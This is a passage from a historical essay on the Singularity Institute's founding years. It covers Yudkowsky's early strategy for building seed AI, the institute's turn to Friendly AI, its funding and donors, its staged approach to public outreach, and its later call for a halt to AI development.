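| Total if a bad Singularity is worth −1 | −0.30 | 0.01 |

Yudkowsky's calculation favors the fast project, but it favors the careful one once it includes the chance that a Singularity goes badly. These numbers don't show that a careful project would have been better in 2000, since that depends on how much the extra time would have reduced the risk, which his original calculation left out.

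Yudkowsky knew that one Singularity might be better than another. He discussed people who preferred uploading to AI because a mind that began as a human might turn out nicer. Even if they were right, he argued, they should not sabotage AI projects, because the fighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. This is a good argument against sabotage, but it does not establish how much care an AI project should take with its own design. Yudkowsky drew a much broader conclusion: "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," about the kind of Singularity.

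### What had changed by September 2000

On 1 September 2000, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan as obsolete. The Institute now intended to use a private team instead of open-source development and to reach the seed AI in only three stages. An AI industry might be unnecessary. He credited the change to the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", which had made the problem look smaller. If the problem proved harder, the Institute would fall back on the old strategy.

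The new strategy was simpler, but it gave outsiders less chance to find mistakes. Under the old one, thousands of programmers would have used and examined Aicore for years before it could rewrite itself. A small private team would have to find its own errors, possibly in less time, but it would not be handing its work to careless competitors. Yudkowsky mentions neither consideration in his note on the change.

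Flare survived for a while. The Institute formally began developing it in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin, and officially cancelled it in 2003.

In early September, Natasha Vita-More, a fellow Extropian, asked whether the Institute meant to study the coming Singularity and find ways to deal with the growth of machine intelligence, or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky's reply survives in a message Brian Atkins sent on 3 September: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Yudkowsky wrote that the founders had refined their analysis until they knew this course was significantly more promising than any other, and added that "time is valuable." Atkins said that John Smart was working on the "other stuff", such as conferences, studies of the Singularity and spreading the idea.

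This is the clearest statement of the Institute's purpose from its first weeks. Vita-More had given Yudkowsky a chance to discuss managing the dangers, and he did not discuss it. But this was a short reply on a mailing list, and he may have thought that building the right superintelligence was the way to deal with the dangers.

### When did Friendly AI become the mission?

Recent versions of Wikipedia's article on the Institute state that its original purpose was to accelerate AI development, and that it turned to managing the risks in 2005. An older copy from 2005, *Yudkowsky*, instead gives the goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and implementing it as software. *Singularity Institute* (2011) states that the organisation began in 2000 "to develop safe artificial intelligence software".

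The Institute's tax returns appear to support the older versions. Timelines quotes the purpose on the first return as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and reports that the Institute used this wording until 2006. A return is better evidence than an encyclopedia article, but this one was almost certainly written after the founding. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a return for 2000, and the IRS's guide to that year's return, *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000), requires a full year's receipts and year-end assets. The Institute therefore could not complete the return until its accounting period ended, and probably did so in 2001.

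By April 2001, Friendly AI was already prominent in the Institute's work. When it announced its tax-exempt status that month, the Institute was promoting Friendly AI to other projects while still planning to build the first transhuman AI itself, according to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Ten days later, Yudkowsky released a draft of "Creating Friendly AI". The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed on 15 June. It described the features and mental architecture that a Friendly AI would need, and analysed how its psychology would differ from a human's.

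Yudkowsky dated the term "Friendly AI" to 2000. A document like this takes months to write, so he was probably working on it by the winter of 2000–01. The idea of Friendly AI therefore appeared less than a year after the founding, and perhaps within a few months, but this does not show that the founders had it in July.

The two accounts of the mission are therefore largely compatible. "Accelerating AI" fairly describes the Plan and the answer to Vita-More, while the tax return describes the Institute as it was by 2001. In both cases the aim was to build a self-improving AI. Friendly AI changed the kind of AI the Institute wanted to build, but did not yet give it any reason to slow down.

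The Institute's turn to safety came before 2005. The evidence includes its work from 2001 and a May 2004 bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), subtitled "A nonprofit and community for humane AI research". The later change, from building AI to reducing its risks, was gradual. In 2007 the stated mission was still to develop AI, though "safe, stable and self-modifying", and to foster a research community. By 2010 it included improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. That year, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) said that the Institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and listed its activities as research, education and conferences. From 2013 the mission was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact,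 and the Institute would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary".

### Yudkowsky's later verdict

Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Timelines places this realisation between 2000 and 2003 and calls it his "naturalistic awakening", after his 2008 post "My Naturalistic Awakening". He also used the word "folly" in the titles of two other 2008 posts about his earlier self, "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly".

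These posts are recollections that Yudkowsky wrote about eight years after the founding, when he had already changed his mind. Documents from the time support the general story but suggest a slower change than the word "awakening" implies. In April 2001, the month he released the draft of "Creating Friendly AI", he revised the Principles and still wrote in them that a superintelligence would probably be highly ethical. He had begun to design a benevolent AI before he gave up the hope that intelligence would make it good anyway. Friendly AI may have been a precaution at first, and it became essential only when he lost that hope.

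### From racing to halting

In the Plan, Yudkowsky told supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the regulations if they passed. He said the Institute should keep copies of its work in several countries so it could move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI completely, the programmers might have to go underground and submit their code anonymously with encryption. He hoped legislators would leave AI alone if they saw that a ban would only send the work abroad. These plans applied Nonsuppression, his principle against restricting the development of technology.

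In 2000, Yudkowsky was preparing to evade a ban on AI by moving the work elsewhere, but he now wants that kind of ban. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, quoted by Timelines, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on training large new AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He also wanted countries to shut down the largest computer clusters and make agreements to prevent such moves.

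The Institute has moved in the same direction. In 2024 it set out to persuade the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI. By 2026 the Institute, now called MIRI, was saying that its efforts had "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that human extinction was the default outcome. It called for a halt to AI development until researchers solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match what people intend. The mission statement on its tax return for 2024, MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), still begins "To ensure that the creation of", as it did in 2013.

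Yudkowsky still believes, as he did in 2000, that the first AI to pass the human level would improve rapidly and decide the future for everyone. He took this as a reason to build it quickly until he stopped expecting it to be good, and then as a reason to prevent anyone from building it. The nanotechnology deadline of 2010 has also passed without nanowar or a seed AI. Delay does less harm if no other catastrophe is about to happen, although people still die of old age in the meantime, as he used to stress.

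His argument against relying on enhanced human intelligence also depended on the deadline. In 2000 he guessed that adults re-engineered to be more rational might appear by 2015, that headbands linking brains to computers might appear by 2020, and that people modified in childhood might be able to contribute to the work by 2030. All these dates were later than his estimate for nanotechnology, and he thought AI was easier to develop. He reserved enhancement for an emergency, when researchers might attach tiny devices to brain cells in the hope of producing someone clever enough to finish the AI. A lasting halt to AI would remove his objection from 2000 by giving enhancement the time he thought it lacked.

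## How did the Institute raise money and present itself?

The Institute's money apparently came at first from the Atkinses, and later from small donations by sympathisers. Yudkowsky had hoped for a rich Silicon Valley backer, but none appeared until 2006. In public he spoke frankly to people who already knew his ideas and planned gentler introductions for everyone else. In April 2001 a reporter read beyond the introductions and quoted the older, stranger essays.

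### The budget in the Plan

Yudkowsky divided the Institute's growth into four stages in the Plan. The Institute would move to the next stage whenever it received enough money, which he thought was "usually random chance". He warned that his figures might not even be the right order of magnitude, because he had found almost no financial histories of nonprofits online. He used the Foresight Institute as one comparison, which spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff in 1999.

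| Stage | Money needed | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton institute | $1,000–12,000 | Legal work for nonprofit status; a board but no projects |
| Short term | $100,000–1 million | One or two projects, with one programmer on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| Middle term | About $10 million | Full programming teams, professional writers, conventions and an office |
| Long term | $100 million–1 billion or more | Enough to reach the Singularity, with research in cognitive science and mass publicity |

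Yudkowsky wanted about $100,000 to start the project properly, with $300,000 available so that it could survive for at least three years. With about $30,000, the founders could launch it and hope for more, returning to part-time work if no more came. With no money at all, three part-time volunteers could make a slow start. He disliked both options because a project that needs extraordinary effort every day has no spare capacity when something goes wrong. Without funding, he would also soon have to cut his own work to "very part-time".

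Yudkowsky expected the money to come from foundations and rich individuals. Foundations usually pay for a particular project, so the Institute might have to do what they liked instead of what mattered most. His example was a "Teacher AI" that would make mathematics fun for children. He wanted to build one eventually, and more foundations would support it than Aicore, but building it first would take time and talent. Individuals could give without such conditions. He hoped for one very rich donor, and he also wanted the Institute to become the favourite charity of every technology millionaire, a goal he called the "Silicon Crusade".

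Yudkowsky saw no point in paid memberships. He thought a fee would be one more barrier to joining, and that no reasonable fee could pay for changing the world. Groups such as the Extropy Institute might need dues to print a newsletter, but a community could stay in touch through a free mailing list. He was willing to take small gifts, and suggested telling donors what their money had bought, such as a programmer's computer. But he did not count on them, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80 per cent of their money from a few large donors.

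### The money that came in

None of the accounts of the founding states how much the Atkinses gave, so it is impossible to say whether they supplied the $300,000. MIRI lists everyone who has given it at least $500,000 since 2000, and the Atkinses are not on the list. Its two anonymous donors were both cryptocurrency investors who gave in 2017 or later. The couple therefore probably gave less than $500,000 in total, which could still have covered everything Yudkowsky had asked for.

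On 8 April 2001 Yudkowsky announced on the Extropians list that the Institute had become a tax-exempt public charity and was "now accepting donations" by cheque or PayPal. The wording suggests that it had made no general appeal in its first nine months. Its costs were low in that period because it had one full-time worker and, according to *Singularity Institute*, operated mainly over the Internet. The same article describes its early contributors as transhumanists and futurists, who were the people most likely to see his announcement.

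The Institute's finances are clearer from 2002, when the figures in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) begin. A prospective donor with no connection to the Institute wrote the report after working through the tax returns. The Institute paid Yudkowsky by research grant from 2002 to 2005 and by salary from 2006. It took in more than it spent in each of the early years, but had only about $32,450 left at the end of 2004. According to the Plan, with a sum close to that, the founders could only launch the project and hope.

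The Institute stated in its returns that it used no public funds for these grants, because Yudkowsky was also an officer. If "public funds" meant gifts from the public, a private backer must have paid him, and the Atkinses are the obvious candidates. But in May 2004 the Institute asked the public to help pay him. In *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004) invited large donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts from others, to raise $20,000 for a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The matching period would last 90 days once the pledges were in, and the first pledge was for $2,000. Perhaps the earlier source of money was running out, or perhaps "public funds" meant government money.

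In the Plan, Yudkowsky argued that full-time contributors should be paid properly and that nobody needed to suffer for the Singularity. Four years later, the Institute was trying to raise a fifth of what he had thought a year with two programmers would require, and it still needed most of the pledges.

Emerson, who had become executive director that March, also published the names of recent donors and the amounts they gave. Edwin Evans had given $7,000, Mikko Rauhala had given $1,200, and two one-time donors had given $200 each. Five other people had promised monthly gifts totaling $280. If all five paid in both March and April, the Institute received $9,160, of which Evans gave 76 per cent, so Yudkowsky's remark about large donors was about right. The monthly gifts would have brought in $3,360 a year.

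Evans was almost certainly the man whose question about banning nanotechnology led to the principle of Nonsuppression in 1999. He has since given MIRI more than $500,000, so the early mailing lists did produce a major donor, though much later than Yudkowsky had hoped. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began giving in 2006, and in 2007 he and two others together gave $323,000. The 2007 gifts are the first in the figures to match the scale of the Plan's second stage.

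Emerson asked every sympathiser to donate regularly, whether $10 or $1,000, and the Institute began sending a free newsletter. It in effect adopted two features of a membership scheme, steady income and regular contact, without charging anyone to take part.

### Introducing the Singularity by degrees

Yudkowsky thought it would be safest if hardly anyone outside technology circles heard of the Singularity and believed in it. He doubted this could last, since someone else would spread the idea if Singularitarians did not. At first, however, the Institute needed only a few funders, writers and brilliant programmers. He estimated that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one useful helper, or perhaps 100 if the readers were already comfortable with advanced technology. He suggested looking for them through the website Slashdot and science-fiction magazines such as *Analog*. Articles in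 *Wired* and celebrity supporters would follow once the Institute looked respectable, and the general public would come last, if at all.

Yudkowsky sorted audiences by "future shock level", a measure of how advanced a technology a person can comfortably think about. He advised writers to try to avoid jumps of more than two levels. In a passage quoted in *SIAI—An Examination*, he warned that a gap of three levels frightens people and that four "can get you burned at the stake".

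The gentlest texts would be magazine articles, interviews and any web page that outsiders linked to. They were meant for people with little exposure to such ideas, so they could mention nanotechnology and AI but should leave out godlike superintelligences. They would point to stronger material, such as "Staring into the Singularity", from which a determined reader could reach the Plan. Yudkowsky knew that serious journalists regarded telling only part of a story as a form of lying. He thought the Web had changed this, because readers could now follow a link to the rest.

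He set a rule for these introductions, which he called "Invariance under the whole story". A writer could leave out details and reduce the scale, but the reasoning, the hopes and the risks had to stay the same. Nobody who read on should feel the introduction had been a lie. Writers also had to believe what they wrote, and could appeal only to emotions they acted on themselves.

In his example, a writer expects superintelligences to rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule. Under the rule, the writer may not describe a few enhanced humans helping with scientific discoveries, because that would be false, but may stay vague about what form the help will take. Readers will then picture something they can cope with, and those who later learn the rest will blame their own imagination.

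This rule prevents false statements, and it is stricter than it first appears, since an introduction that hid the risk of extinction would break it. But it still lets a writer mislead people. In the example, the writer knows what readers will wrongly imagine and relies on it. Yudkowsky himself reckoned that most readers would never follow the link, so they would keep the wrong picture. He treated the difference between modest help and a rebuilt Solar System as a matter of scale, but many people who would welcome the first would oppose the second. A fairer test would be whether readers who stopped at the introduction would still support the project if someone told them everything.

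He also advised writers to let people feel the appeal of the Singularity before discussing its dangers at length. He considered this honest as long as nobody used people's attachment to the idea to argue that there were no dangers. This order is natural for an explanation, but people already attached to an idea tend to judge its risks leniently.

### Insiders and near neighbours

The tone was informal on the Extropians list, where people had known Yudkowsky for years. In early September 2000, some Singularitarians wanted to call themselves "Singularians", and John Smart had asked for a formal vote. John Grigg proposed "Eliezerarians", with a winking face. "Wash out your mouth with soap, Grigg!" Yudkowsky replied on 2 September. "This is not a cult." He wrote that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian, and that people cared what he thought only because they were walking in the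 same direction. He told Grigg to read the principle of Independence.

The scolding was clearly playful, but it contained a serious answer. That answer did not address his influence over the movement in practice, which the joke depended on.

In his notice to the Foresight Institute's readers about the tax exemption, Yudkowsky (2001) explained what seed AI and Friendly AI were, which he had not done for the Extropians. He stated the Singularity Institute's long-term aim plainly, which was to "directly implement the Singularity". He also reminded readers about a Singularity discussion group at that weekend's Foresight gathering. This openness was consistent with his rule, because people who followed nanotechnology needed little protection from future shock.

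The Institute had its own website by September 2000, though Yudkowsky kept the Principles at a separate address. By the spring of 2001 the site included a donation form, a book-length text on Friendly AI, and a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which Ray Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net republished on 3 May. The introduction defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity, contrasted it with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, and directed readers to the longer text. Yudkowsky had recommended this kind of introduction in the Plan.

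### "Call me when you have running code"

The Institute gained wider attention on 19 April 2001, the day after it released its draft on Friendly AI, when Wired News published the profile *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001). The profile introduced Yudkowsky as a 21-year-old self-proclaimed genius who had skipped high school and college, and Brian Atkins took its photograph. McCullagh reported that Yudkowsky had spent eight months on the draft, so he would have started it around August 2000, within weeks of the Institute's founding.

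McCullagh went well beyond the introductory material. He quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky had written, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," and had said he would side with the machines if he had to choose. He ended with an autobiographical essay in which Yudkowsky said that only he could save the world. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had expected busy journalists to stop at the introductions, and had worried about careless ones who found the stronger texts. McCullagh took his quotations from Yudkowsky's own essays but did not say when Yudkowsky had written them or whether he still agreed with them. An essay about siding with the machines fitted badly with a new document about making them benevolent. The invariance rule did not cover old pages that an author left online after changing his mind.

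The experts McCullagh consulted were unimpressed. One well-known researcher, whom he did not name, called the draft "worthless speculation" and asked for running code. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said he was not concerned because building a reasonably intelligent system was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. His argument depends on having time to make the system friendly after building it, and Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to improve too quickly for that.

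The same day, Yudkowsky (2001) complained to McCullagh in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* that the article had too much about him and too little about Friendly AI. He would rather "turn grey and faceless" than let his life story get in the way. He wished McCullagh had included even one technical idea, or the sentence saying that an AI would want to be friendly rather than have friendliness imposed on it. The Institute openly admitted that it had no code and begged people for the money to start writing some. He asked how anyone would know that the Institute deserved funding if it did nothing in the meantime.

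His complaint about the missing ideas was fair, but much of the personal material came from his own public essays. He may have thought so too. He revised the Principles on the day the article appeared and the Plan six days later, possibly because he expected new readers.

Some Extropians shared the researchers' doubts. Eugene Leitl did not believe the project was real and wrote that nothing convinces better than "a killer demo". Adrian Tymes complained that he had offered many months earlier to help build part of the system, apparently Flare, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for the notes. Tymes wanted Yudkowsky to publish the notes even if they were incomplete, because other people could then find the gaps, and writing them down would show Yudkowsky whether he really had a design. Tymes thought the publicity might also attract helpers, who would not wait long.

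Yudkowsky answered that the Institute had "a total of one full-time guy", who was busy with Friendly AI, and that Flare could not start until someone could run it full-time. As an example of what he did put first, he described writing a paper with diagrams in about a week when Ben Goertzel of the AI company Webmind asked how to make its system Friendly. Webmind then collapsed, and the Institute lost the test case it had hoped for. Five days later another subscriber, Matthew Gingell, told Yudkowsky to stop posting and accomplish something whose merit would be obvious. Yudkowsky replied that he was documenting the pieces one by one, and asked critics to discuss the one he had finished.

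The lack of staff explains the delay but does not fully answer Tymes's point. Rough notes would have taken less time than a finished specification, and the Plan had relied on outside programmers for much of the work. The Institute needed results to attract money, and a capable volunteer was one of the few ways to get them without raising money first. It did launch Flare three months later, on 23 July.

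### A milder description by 2004

By the time of its first bulletin, the Institute was also addressing people who had never heard of the Extropians. It planned a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" to coincide with the July 2004 film *I, Robot* and get filmgoers to ask whether Asimov's laws of robotics could make a machine moral. Emerson described the Institute's work as "responsible intelligence enhancement" and offered donors a chance at "rational philanthropy". He wrote that greater intelligence would make it much easier to treat Alzheimer's disease and AIDS.

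This is close to what Yudkowsky had recommended in the Plan. He could sincerely make the claim about disease, and it leaves readers to imagine something far smaller than a rebuilt Solar System. But Emerson was open about the danger, and told readers that the Institute would not begin any project that might threaten humanity's existence until it had proved that the result would be good for everyone. This gave the Institute a new answer for people who wanted to see running code. In 2001 Yudkowsky had said that it could not afford to write any. Now its policy forbade it to start building the AI until the theory of Friendliness was ready.
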